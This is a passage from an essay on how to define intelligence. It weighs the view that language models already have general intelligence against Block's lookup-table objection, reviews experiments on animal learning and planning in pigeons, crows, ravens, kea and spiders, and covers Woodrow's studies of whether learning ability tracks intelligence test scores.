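The most prominent recent defence of the competence view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. (The lead author is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Chen who defined intelligence as a kind of prediction.) They use a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

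Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four authors work, reports that they sort the evidence into increasingly hard levels, which they think is how people judge one another. The lowest level is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026 they said that the best models had reached the first two levels. The theorems that AI systems proved later that year are some evidence about the third.

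A common objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes proponents of the competence view, who reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. So two systems can be equally intelligent even if one learns more efficiently.

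The example is true of chess but less convincing about intelligence. Most people would say that the two masters play equally well and that the one who needed only a year is probably cleverer. In a related complaint at Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi argued that the gap between a child and a language model is so large that it points to a difference in kind, with the child recognising a pattern where the model relies on sheer quantity of data. That inference is doubtful, because models do recognise new patterns from a few examples in their input. Training data is also a poor comparison with childhood if some of what a child brings to language came from evolution.

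Chen and colleagues' definition gives them a stronger defence, because it covers almost all cognitive tasks, and one skill like chess is a poor stand-in for them. A person who could do nearly everything that other people can do would count as intelligent however long it had taken. But learning is itself one of the things people can do. A new employee who finds out what particular clients like, and remembers it, is doing a cognitive task. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes tasks like this one, a frozen model needs some way of retaining what it finds out, such as written notes it can consult later. So on the competence view learning still counts, but as one ability among many, which a system can lack and still be intelligent.

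A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) likened comparing LLMs with people to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its speed and path with a bird's, and announcing that one has achieved flight. The commenter argued that models use data, memory and energy on a scale that no person could, so a fair comparison should hold these equal. But the projectile isn't flying because it can't turn, land or take off again. If it could do everything a bird does, people would say it flew, regardless of how much gunpowder it used.

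### Amnesia and IQ

There are also natural cases in which a person seems to keep their abilities without being able to learn much that is new. Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known in the scientific literature as H.M. until his death, scored 104 on an IQ test before his operation and 112 two years after it. The rise may only mean that he was having fewer seizures, but his measured intelligence had not fallen. He could follow a conversation and solve a problem, but a few minutes later he would not know that he had done so.

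The usual reply is that he was relying on 27 years of earlier learning. That may explain where his intelligence came from, but it doesn't explain why intelligence should require that a person can still learn.

In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three cases that seemed at the time to avoid this reply. The three young people had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one at about four and one at nine. None could reliably remember the day's events, find their way around familiar places or keep track of appointments. Yet all three went to ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write, and their language and general knowledge were in the low-average to average range.

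The child injured at birth had no earlier learning to draw on. But these children aren't evidence of intelligence without learning, because they went on to learn a language and many facts. They lacked memory for events, and their case suggests that people can learn facts without it. Molaison, who learned hardly any new facts as an adult, remains the better example of ability without new learning, though his abilities came from years of earlier learning. Amnesia therefore counts against the claim that an intelligent person must be able to learn now, but not against the claim that intelligence has to come from learning.

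### What a chick knows

Newborn birds are a better test of that second claim. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, collect experiments on chicks with no relevant experience. The chicks will go round a barrier to reach something they want, even if they must first move away from it. When choosing between two screens, they take account of where an object could be hidden. They also recognise partly hidden objects and can tell apart small quantities, as well as quantities between five and ten.

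Ducklings imprint on objects they see soon after hatching, which means they become attached to the objects and follow them. Experimenters let ducklings imprint on a pair of identical objects, then showed them two pairs of new objects, one identical and one different. The ducklings preferred to approach the identical pair. Bastos and Taylor conclude that ducklings have an innate ability to distinguish the abstract concepts "same" and "different".

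Imprinting is a quick form of learning, so these ducklings had learned what to follow. But nobody had rewarded them for attending to sameness or shown them a series of examples, and one exposure can't have taught them the idea of sameness from nothing. They must have hatched with the means of noticing it. This differs from the beaver's habit of plastering mud wherever it hears running water, because the ducklings applied the relation to objects that were new to them.

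A defender of the learning view can say that evolution did the chick's learning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave this idea its best-known form in 2019. He argued that animals are born with brains so well organised that they need to learn little, and that training a neural network resembles evolution at least as much as anything an animal does in its lifetime. The human genome can hold about six billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, each with about a thousand connections, and specifying the target of each connection takes about 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. So animals must inherit compact rules for building a brain, and Zador suggested that the genome's limited capacity may favour rules that work in many circumstances.

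The comparison between evolution and learning is fair. MENACE improved because Michie took away the beads that had led to defeats, much as natural selection removes animals whose behaviour fails. But it is hard to say who did the learning. If learning is a change caused by a system's own experience, the learner can't be the chick, which has had no relevant experience. It might be the population of chickens over millions of years, but the population can't look behind a screen. On the learning view, a chick would have to be intelligent because of what happened to other birds.

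If a system can be intelligent because of what others learned, then Deep Blue also counts as intelligent, since its engineers and the grandmaster who worked with them had learned plenty of chess. The copy of the frozen program counts too. If "learning" covers every process that fits a thing to its surroundings, it also covers the evolution of the tortoise's shell. The learning view then excludes nothing that the competence view would accept, except an ability that arose by luck.

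The remaining claim is about where abilities come from. A complex ability probably never appears without a long process of trying things and keeping what works, whether in a lifetime, a species or a computer. This seems true and important, and someone who defines intelligence as competence has no reason to deny it. Zador's argument is also a good guide to how engineers might divide the work between the built-in and the learned.

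### Block's table

The most serious objection to the competence view is the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument that a machine could behave in all the right ways without being intelligent. Block was criticising the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people who exchange typed messages with it can tell it from a person. He strengthened the test by requiring the machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything the other party types.

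Block then imagined programmers who list every one-hour conversation that could be typed and keep only those in which one party comes across as sensible throughout. The judge types a first remark. The machine finds a conversation in the list that opens with that remark and types the next line. The judge answers, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always has a sensible reply, because the programmers have allowed for everything the judge might type. But it only looks up replies, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in Grant, 2022).

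Block uses this case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue for psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If he is right, no list of things a system can do, including Legg and Hutter's, will settle whether it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter define an agent as any rule that goes from past events to the next action, and Block's table is such a rule written out line by line. They place no limits on how an agent works inside, so the machine would score the same as a person who gave the same replies.

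One response is that nobody could build the table. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and spoke 30 times in the hour, the table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, paths, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a more careful calculation based on the information capacity of space and time. It concludes that a machine with only memorised answers could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

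The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the table at Daily Nous as an objection to Chen and colleagues, thinks its size does not matter. In his view the argument is about a concept, so an imaginary machine is enough to show that unintelligent systems could produce intelligent behaviour. How small such a system could be is a separate question, and he thinks language models show that one can be small enough to exist, since he considers them unintelligent.

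Maudlin and Shieber are both right about their own questions. If "intelligent" just meant "behaves sensibly", the table machine would be intelligent by definition, which most people are reluctant to accept. But anyone who has talked to a real machine for an hour can be sure that it isn't Block's table machine. Its good answers must come from some process that handles far more cases than it stores, and Maudlin, in his remark about language models, assumes without argument that this process is no more intelligent than looking things up.

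Another response is to accept the conclusion. Ng allows that systems that rely on memorising or on listing every case can be intelligent, and thinks people underrate memorisation. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the competence view attractive. Many people call a chick or a calculus program clever because they think it can deal with a case nobody prepared it for.

One could argue that the table lacks intelligence because it can't learn. Turing made a similar point about thirty years before Block's paper, in a passage that *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes. He granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but thought it would give itself away by repeating the same kind of mistake, "unable to correct itself, or to be corrected by argument from outside". He thought a machine that learned by experience would be much more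 impressive.

Turing's test would catch an ordinary pre-programmed machine, but not Block's, which looks up its replies in a table of conversations. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules, and points out a mistake in the machine's first move. A sensible person would apologise and play better next time, so the table contains a conversation in which the machine does the same. During the hour-long conversation, it seems to learn as well as anyone. If Block's machine shows that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, it also shows that behaving like a learner isn't enough. Anyone who rules out the machine because it isn't really learning has to appeal to what happens inside it, as Block does.

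Block himself, posting as NedBlock (2010) in an online discussion, stressed that the programmers have anticipated everything the judge could say in the time allowed, and this time he said the machine has the intelligence of a juke-box. That suggests the competence view could be modestly repaired by requiring, roughly, that an intelligent system produce its answers from a mechanism much smaller than the list of cases it can handle. For example, a table for multiplying any two eight-digit numbers would need 10¹⁶ entries, one for each pair, but a pocket calculator uses a short procedure that nobody had to work out separately for each pair. Block's machine would fail this requirement, while the calculator would meet it but still fall short of general intelligence for the reason Chen and colleagues give, that it can only calculate.

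With this repair, what goes on inside a system matters, so the account is no longer purely about competence. It still doesn't require learning, because the calculator meets the condition with a procedure that came from an engineer. Deep Blue would meet it too, since it could work out what to play in positions its makers had never seen.

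## Whether animals do more than form associations

Long before Block imagined a machine that gives sensible replies without intelligence, students of animal behaviour worried that animals could also seem more intelligent than they were. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could get out of the garden by lifting the latch of the gate with its head. Morgan had seen the dog learn this gradually after a chance success, so he did not need to assume that it understood latches. Tony liked to put its head through the railings to watch the road, and one day it happened to do so under the latch. It then fumbled for weeks before it went straight to the right gap.

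Morgan's canon guarded well against the kind of anecdote Romanes had collected. But someone who applies it strictly can never credit an animal with reasoning, because a long enough list of learned responses will account for any single performance. Morgan later added that a higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability. Much of the research since then has been a search for that evidence.

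### Puzzle boxes and crates

Edward Thorndike shut cats in a wooden cage whose door opened when the cat pulled a string. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cat would squeeze, claw and bite at the bars until it happened to claw the loop of the string. Over repeated trials, it did less of everything else and got out sooner. Thorndike thought rewarded accidents like this were enough to explain how animals solve problems.

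Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, argued that a cat in the cage could only stumble on the answer because it could not see how the string worked the door. He set problems with all the parts in view. In one, he hung a banana out of reach and left a crate about two and a half metres away. All six chimpanzees jumped at the fruit in vain. Then one, Sultan, paced about for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the right spot, sprang up from it and tore the banana down. Köhler called this sudden solution insight.

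Researchers who study animals now usually define insight as a sudden new solution that did not come from trial and error. Shupe objects that psychologists identify insight in people by a reported "aha" feeling, and that most of the animal cases are better described as means–end reasoning, which is choosing an action because of what it will bring about.

Nobody knew what Sultan had learned before the test, so Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, used pigeons and supplied the relevant experience themselves. Pigeons do not normally push objects about or climb on them to reach things. The experimenters rewarded birds for pushing a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they kept moving around the base of the wall. In other sessions, they fixed the box in place and rewarded the same birds for climbing onto it and pecking a toy banana. The birds also learned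 that jumping and flying at the banana earned no reward. For the test, the experimenters hung the banana out of reach, put the box elsewhere and removed the spot.

The first three birds behaved almost alike. Each stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course. It stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked. People who watched the films credited the pigeons with all sorts of thoughts and feelings. But birds that had learned to climb but not to push left the box where it was. Birds that had learned to push in no particular direction wandered around with it, though one of them got it under the banana after 14 minutes.

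Epstein and colleagues explained the performance as a chain. By pushing the box, the bird produced the scene in which it had learned to climb. They said they could not fully explain why it pushed the box towards the banana, when it had only learned to push towards a spot, and suggested that the banana had taken over the spot's role. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a test of this idea in which two pigeons learned to push the box away from the spot. One then pushed it away from the banana, and the other did not push at all. A bird that understood what the box was for would have pushed it under the banana. Cook and Fowler (2014) gave pigeons a choice of two boxes, only one of which they could stand on, and the birds pushed both.

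These pigeons were probably not reasoning about means and ends. The result shows that a sudden, smooth and apparently thoughtful solution is weak evidence of reasoning unless the experimenter knows the animal's past, but it does not show how Sultan solved the problem.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail went further and saw every reason to suppose that the pigeons had solved the problem exactly as the chimpanzee had, according to *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (Scarf and Colombo, 2020). In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he had proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in kind or degree. He called this the null hypothesis, to hold until someone disproves it, and defended it in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987). He thought people were the exception because they alone have an inborn device for acquiring language.

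Macphail considered association central to animal intelligence. Knowing what causes what is useful in every habitat, and an animal that learns which events go together will usually learn the causes. He thought that apparent differences in intelligence between species came from what he called contextual variables, such as eyesight, hunger or how well the apparatus suited the animal's body. In one of his examples, the experimenter keeps swapping which of two options brings food. Rats adjust faster with each swap, and in the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman reported that goldfish did not. That would have meant that rats had some mechanism beyond simple association that goldfish lacked, but Bitterman later withdrew the conclusion.

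Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe tests of whether pigeons can learn a matching rule. A pigeon sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the circle over a vertical line. If it has learned to pick whatever matches, it should also do well straight away with red and green. For years pigeons mostly failed this test while monkeys passed. Then an experimenter varied how often the birds had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all could not match new stimuli, but birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times could. Colombo's own pigeons still failed after 20 pecks when they had trained with only two stimuli. Two stimuli make only four displays, which are easy to memorise, so these birds did not need a rule. Birds trained with three stimuli, which make twelve displays, matched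 new stimuli as well as monkeys did. Whether an animal learns a rule or a set of associations can therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on what kind of animal it is.

Macphail's claim about differences of degree has held up less well. Scarf and Colombo compared pigeons and monkeys that had learned to put pictures in order by the number of items in them. When tested on pairs of larger numbers than they had seen in training, the monkeys were right 74% of the time and the pigeons 73.6%, and both made more mistakes when the numbers were close together. But the monkeys finished training within months, whereas the pigeons took well over a year on shorter lists. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall edited a 2020 journal issue that revisited Macphail's claims. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021), they report that nearly all the contributors accepted that animals do not differ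 in kind, but most thought that they differ in degree.

### Finding hidden food

Bastos and Taylor were among the contributors who disagreed most with Macphail. They point out that context should cause more trouble for comparisons between distantly related species, since it is harder to design one fair test for an ape and a crow than for an ape and a monkey. The evidence does not fit this pattern.

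In one test, the experimenter puts food in a container, moves the container behind several screens, and then shows the animal that it is empty. The animal has to work out that the food is behind one of the screens. Great apes, parrots and the crow family succeed. Many other mammals and ring doves fail, even though they can find food that they saw go behind a screen, so poor eyesight or low motivation is unlikely to be the reason. In a harder test, the experimenter hides food under one of two cups and then swaps the cups. Only parrots and primates have clearly succeeded, while dogs, cats, pigs, goats, dolphins and bears either fail or may be using learned shortcuts.

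Another test requires reasoning by exclusion. The experimenter hides food under one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. Apes, parrots and crows readily choose the other cup. Some capuchin monkeys also do, while squirrel monkeys and rats apparently do not.

These results are good evidence that species differ but weaker evidence that animals reason. With two cups, an animal can always choose correctly by avoiding the cup it has just seen empty, without concluding anything about the other one. An animal could also pass some versions of the screen test by searching wherever the container was last. The cup-swapping test is more convincing because the animal has to search somewhere other than where it saw the food disappear.

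### Kea and the two jars

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested whether kea, a New Zealand mountain parrot, can judge probabilities. Six birds learned that they could exchange black tokens for food and that orange tokens were worthless. An experimenter then reached into two transparent jars of mixed tokens, took one token from each, hidden in a closed fist, and let the bird choose a fist. The table shows the jars, the probability of drawing a black token from each, and how many birds chose the better jar clearly more often than chance in their first 20 trials.

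| Better jar | Worse jar | Chance of black | Black minus orange | Birds succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 black, 20 orange | 20 black, 100 orange | 83% against 17% | +80 against −80 | 3 of 6 |
| 20 black, 4 orange | 20 black, 100 orange | 83% against 17% | +16 against −80 | 4 of 6 |
| 57 black, 63 orange | 3 black, 63 orange | 48% against 5% | −6 against −60 | 6 of 6 |

A bird that chose the jar with more black tokens would have had to guess in the second row, where both jars hold the same number of them, and one that chose the jar with fewer orange tokens would have had to guess in the third. Bastos and Taylor conclude that the kea compared proportions. But subtracting the number of orange tokens from the number of black ones also gives the right answer every time, as the fourth column shows. An associative learner would naturally behave this way if each black token added some attraction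 and each orange token took some away.

In the first of two harder experiments, a barrier divided each jar so that the birds could reach only the tokens above it. The jars had the same contents overall, and five of the six birds chose between them based on the tokens above the barrier. In the second, the birds watched one person look into a mostly orange jar and pick out black tokens, and another take black tokens from a mostly black jar without looking. When both people then drew from jars with equal numbers of black and orange tokens, three of the six kea preferred the person who had seemed to be choosing. Bastos and Taylor think that these birds understood that person's bias toward black tokens. They may have, but a learning rule driven by surprise could produce the same preference. A black token from a mostly orange jar is more surprising, so the person who drew it would get more credit.

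In *Addendum* (2020), Bastos and Taylor reported that tokens had sometimes been visible between the experimenters' fingers. Correcting for this changed the results little, and in a new control with equal jars, no kea could tell which fist held the black token. *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* later reported that giraffes, which have small brains for their size, learned the first task in an average of 1.2 sessions, compared with 3.9 for the kea. This makes it less likely that the task requires a rare ability.

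### Crows that use tools to get tools

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) reported in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that captive crows can use up to three tools in a row to get food. This need not involve planning if all the parts are in view, because the sight of each result can prompt the next action, as in Epstein's pigeons. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) therefore put each stage behind a wooden screen so that the crow could not see it from the others.

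In one problem, a crow started with a short stick. One compartment held a stone in a tube, another held a second stick in a tube, and the last held meat on a platform that only a dropped stone would release. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone, ignore the other stick, and take the stone to the platform. Of the 11 crows that began with this problem, four soon reached 16 correct out of 20 with few errors, and four more reached that score within 43 trials. They did worse on the reverse problem, which began with a stone.

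In the next experiment, eight crows faced a mixture of problems. Sometimes they needed to use a stone to get a stick, and sometimes they had to take the stone straight to the meat. Three birds mastered the mixture within 60 trials and another in 69. One bird failed despite having scored 20 out of 20 earlier. Three of the successful birds then had to choose between two pieces of apparatus rather than two tools. They scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 when they began with a stick, but none did this well within 20 trials when they began with a stone.

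Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead with tools. The mixed problems rule out the idea that the crows just liked stones or always took them to the same place. But the birds were trained at length beforehand and got food for correct solutions during the tests, so they could have learned separately what to do in each arrangement. The best evidence against that is the new arrangement, but this evidence comes from three birds and one of the arrangement's two versions.

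*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes an experiment in which crows watched an experimenter set up one of several devices and later chose an object to use on it. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the device they had seen, which a fixed preference for one object cannot explain.

### How value travels back from the food

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran the best-known experiment on planning in ravens in 2017. Ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to get food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also handled other objects that never earned them anything. The experimenters then offered them a stone or a cap among three useless objects, 15 minutes or, in one test, 17 hours before they could use it. The ravens usually took the useful object, even when they were also offered a small piece of food to eat right away. Kabadayi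 and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly, as apes do. A simpler explanation is that the ravens preferred the stone and the cap because they had learned to associate them with food.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this experiment with a learner that cannot imagine the future. It stores the value of each action, like the model-free rat in the cheese maze, and also the value of each situation. After every step, both values move a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next, which may be food or another situation that has become valuable. Animal trainers use the same effect. Once a rabbit has often heard a click before food, it will work for the click alone.

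Suppose a raven has to take a stone from a tray, carry it to a box and drop it in to get food worth 6. All the values start at 0. On the first run, only the last step leads to food, so the values of dropping the stone and of being at the box both rise to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second run, carrying the stone leads to a box that is now worth 1.2, so the value of carrying it rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. On the third run, taking the stone leads to a situation worth 0.24, so the value of taking it rises to 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.05.

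| Rewarded runs | Take the stone | Carry it to the box | Drop it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 3.75 | 5.36 |
| 35 | 5.89 | 5.98 | 6.00 |

Next, the raven is offered the stone or a snack worth 2. Lind's learner chooses an option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. It would take the stone 48% of the time after 10 runs and 98% of the time after 35 runs, the number the ravens had with the bottle caps. It would seem to be refusing a small treat now for a bigger one later. A long wait makes no difference, because the values are in long-term memory. If the learner didn't learn the values of situations, the value of taking the stone would stay at 0, since no food follows it directly, and the learner would usually take the snack.

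The simulated birds followed the real results fairly closely, although the real ones did better with the stone. The model also reproduced the lower scores of apes in a similar experiment, because the apes had practised less and had not learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. It fitted worst when the apes no longer had to use the tool and could get the food just by bringing it back. They did so in 2 of 16 trials, less often than in the model. Lind claims only that these experiments cannot rule out association. That seems right, so although the ravens may have been planning, their choices are not evidence that they were.

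### Solutions without practice

Lind's explanation depends on practice. In the table, the first step gains no value until the third rewarded run, so the explanation cannot account for an animal that gets a long sequence right the first time. Newborn chicks do this when they go round a barrier, and *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, does something more elaborate.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with *Portia*, a spider whose brain would fit on a pinhead. Each spider stood on a tower from which it could see prey in one box and dead leaves in another, each box at the end of its own walkway. To reach the prey without getting wet, the spider had to climb down and walk away from the prey to the foot of the correct walkway. The experimenters emptied both boxes once the spider left the tower. Each spider had one trial and no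 training, and 251 chose the correct walkway while 15 chose the wrong one.

Cross and colleagues think the spider *Portia* is what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that tries out actions in thought. The procedure it inherits may be simpler than that, such as tracing a walkway from the prey back to where the walkway begins. Either way, the spider cannot have learned the route by association, because it had never walked it.

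Vertebrates also solve some problems with little or no practice. Shupe thinks the best cases involve food floating in a deep tube of water. Orangutans have spat water into the tube to raise a peanut, and rooks have dropped stones in, often in their first session. Each stone brings the food visibly closer, which may reward the bird and lead it to drop another. But Shupe also lists a later experiment in which orangutans succeeded without that visual feedback.

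Ravens hide food more hastily when another raven is watching. In an experiment that Bastos and Taylor describe, ravens that had looked through a peephole later heard recorded raven calls from the room behind it. They hid their food as fast as if they could see another raven, but only if the peephole was open. They seem to have used their own experience of looking through the peephole to judge what another bird could see, which is more than a learned response to being stared at.

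### Why failures are hard to read

To disprove Macphail's claim that species do not differ in intelligence, researchers must show that one species cannot do something another can. A failed test rarely shows this, because the setup may be what made the animal fail. In the trap-tube task, for example, an animal uses a stick to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap in the floor. Apes did poorly when they had to push the food away from them, but learned much faster when they could pull it towards them. They also stopped avoiding the trap when the experimenters turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. An animal that had only learned to steer away from the trap would have kept avoiding it.

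Macphail refused to accept rankings of species until researchers consistently reported that some species had failed. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this unfair, since failures are hard to publish, usually because context might explain them.

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In one, the animals found food several times in the same place and then watched it being moved somewhere else. In the other, they learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food and then had to do the same with a transparent one without bumping into the front. Species with larger brains did better, which MacLean and colleagues took as a clue to how self-control evolved.

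Later studies weakened this conclusion. *Self-control has a social role in primates* re-analysed the results and found that only monkeys and apes had beaten chance when the food moved. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reported that these birds did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains. Parrots are very good at waiting for a larger reward but do badly on the cylinder task, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether the task is a poor measure. A bird that pecks the front of a clear cylinder might lack self-control, or it might be unused to transparent things or curious about them.

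For this reason, how an animal fails can be more informative than whether it fails. Scarf and Colombo looked for the same mistakes in pigeons and monkeys. The upside-down tube test follows the same principle, because a learner with a fixed habit acts differently from one that understands the trap.

### Memory for order

Macphail made his exception for people because of language, above all syntax, in which word order changes meaning. He thought that the apes and other animals taught to use symbols had mostly learned to associate them with objects. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, replies that trained dolphins could follow unfamiliar five-part instructions, such as to take the right-hand hoop to the frisbee at the top. They had to use the order of the signs to know which object to move. Her parrot, Alex, learned to say the colour of the bigger or smaller of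 two objects. He could do this with new shapes and materials without more training, and when the two objects were the same size he said "none", a word he had learned for something else.

Rats can also learn about order. *Simplicity From Complexity in Vertebrate Behavior* (Fountain, Dyer and Jackman, 2020) describes experiments in which rats learn long patterns of responses in a chamber with eight levers, one on each wall. In the pattern 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5 and so on, lever 3 comes before lever 2 at one point and before lever 4 at another, so a rat that had only associated each lever with the next would keep making mistakes. Rats learn such patterns partly by learning the rules behind them, but they also use associations and counting. Fountain and colleagues' associative model predicted very well how rats learn sequences of larger and smaller food rewards, but it could not account for these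 patterns.

People may still differ in kind from other animals here. In 2023 Johan Lind and colleagues reported that bonobos, among our closest relatives, could not learn to tell two stimuli in one order from the same two reversed, even after more than 2,000 trials. People learned it almost immediately. Unlike the rats, which had practised one pattern many times, the bonobos had to remember which of two things had just come first. If animals in general are bad at that, it would limit what they can learn from any event whose meaning depends on order, including most sentences. The claim is plausible but not established, because the evidence from apes so far comes from a few bonobos.

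### What would settle it

Pepperberg thinks that whether everything reduces to association "depends solely on one's theoretical framework". This is too pessimistic, though "association" does have two quite different meanings. It can mean the stored values of a model-free learner, or it can mean stored links between events, which an animal can combine when it has to choose.

Stored values can explain Thorndike's cats and, with some generalisation, Epstein's pigeons. With Lind's addition they also explain the ravens and perhaps most of what the kea did. They cannot explain why rats stop pressing a lever for food that has since made them ill, so animals do more than form associations if association means only stored values. Stored links can explain the rats, but the more freely an animal can combine links, the less association differs from reasoning. The crows' mixed problems are hard to explain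 by links, though they do not refute that explanation, and patterns with rules are harder. Links cannot explain *Portia*'s detours, because the spider had no relevant experience to store.

Macphail hoped that his critics would invent "tasks which associative devices could not solve". No single task can rule out every device that might be called associative, but an experiment can distinguish Lind's learner from one that plans. After its 35 runs, the raven would inspect the box, now jammed, with no stone present, until it expected nothing from the box. It would then choose between the stone and the snack, and the stone would earn no food during the test. A raven that works out what the stone leads to should take the snack the first time. Lind's learner would have lowered the value of the box, but its value for taking the stone would still be 5.89. It would have to take the stone 11 times without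 reward before that value fell below 2.

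## Whether there is one general intelligence, and whether good learners have more of it

Macphail's argument was about species, but differences between members of the same species give a direct test of the 1921 view that intelligence is the ability to learn. If that view is right, people who learn faster should score higher on intelligence tests. Herbert Woodrow, who had defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", later ran this test, and the result went against his definition.

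### Thirty-nine days of practice

In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), Woodrow had 56 people practise seven tasks for 39 days. They added rows of numbers, rearranged letters into words, replaced letters with digits from a key, crossed out vowels according to a set of rules, reproduced patterns of spots from memory, estimated lengths, and drew as many small five-line "gates" as they could in ten minutes. They also took intelligence tests. Average scores rose from 47 to 86 correct digits in adding, and from 34 to 51 words in rearranging letters.

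Woodrow measured each person's gain as their average over the last days minus their average over the first days. People who gained a lot on one task did not generally gain a lot on the others, so he found no sign of a general ability to improve. On six of the seven tasks, gains had almost no correlation with intelligence test scores. The exception was crossing out vowels, where the correlation was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1946 he concluded that the ability to learn could not be equated with the ability that intelligence tests measure.

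He also found that practice changed which abilities a task depended on. Scores for crossing out vowels at first had a correlation of only 0.14 with a factor that he thought might be speed in perceiving detail, but after practice the correlation was 0.75. Adding came to depend much more on what looked like a numerical ability. So the abilities that make someone good at a new task may differ from those that make them good at it after practice.

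Most of the tasks required little understanding, which limits what the experiment can show. Someone who draws gates for 39 days, for example, mainly learns to move a pencil faster. Ranking people by their gains also depends on the scoring scale because, as Woodrow pointed out, going from 90 to 95 may take a much greater increase in ability than going from 40 to 45, or the reverse.

### Why gains are hard to measure

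The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck, such as a bad night's sleep or a good guess. Suppose a class takes one test before a course and another after it. Both tests have a reliability of 0.9, and the two sets of scores correlate 0.8. If each set of scores has a variance (the standard measure of variation) of 100, real differences account for 90 and luck for 10.

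Each student's gain is the second score minus the first. The variance of the gains is the sum of the two variances minus twice the amount that the two sets of scores share, which is 0.8 × 100 = 80. That gives 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. The luck on one day has nothing to do with the luck on the other, so none of it cancels out, and it contributes 10 + 10 = 20. Half of the variation in the gains is therefore luck, and their reliability is only 0.5, although both tests were good. When the two tests are equally reliable and their scores equally spread out, the general rule is

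reliability of the gain = (reliability of the tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

which here is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Subtraction removes most of what is stable about people and keeps all the luck.

Unreliable gain scores can hide a real connection between learning and intelligence. If the gains had a reliability of 0.5, the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between them were 0.5, the researcher would expect to see a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.34. Luck also makes people who start low look like better learners than they are, because someone who does badly on the first test by chance will usually seem to improve on the second.

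Woodrow knew about this problem and reduced it by averaging several days' scores, which gave his tests an average reliability of 0.94. If his first and last scores correlated 0.8, the gains would have had a reliability of 0.7, and a true correlation of 0.5 between gains and intelligence would have shown up as about 0.4. Even with 56 people, he would probably have noticed a correlation of that size on most of the seven tasks. Chance may have hidden a weak link between gains and intelligence, but probably not a strong one.

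### Learning arbitrary pairs

Psychologists can avoid the problem by teaching people something nobody can know beforehand, so that everyone starts from zero and no subtraction is necessary. They often use arbitrary pairs of words, such as "cat" and "pie", and later give the first word and ask for the second. In a harder version, people learn three responses to each word.

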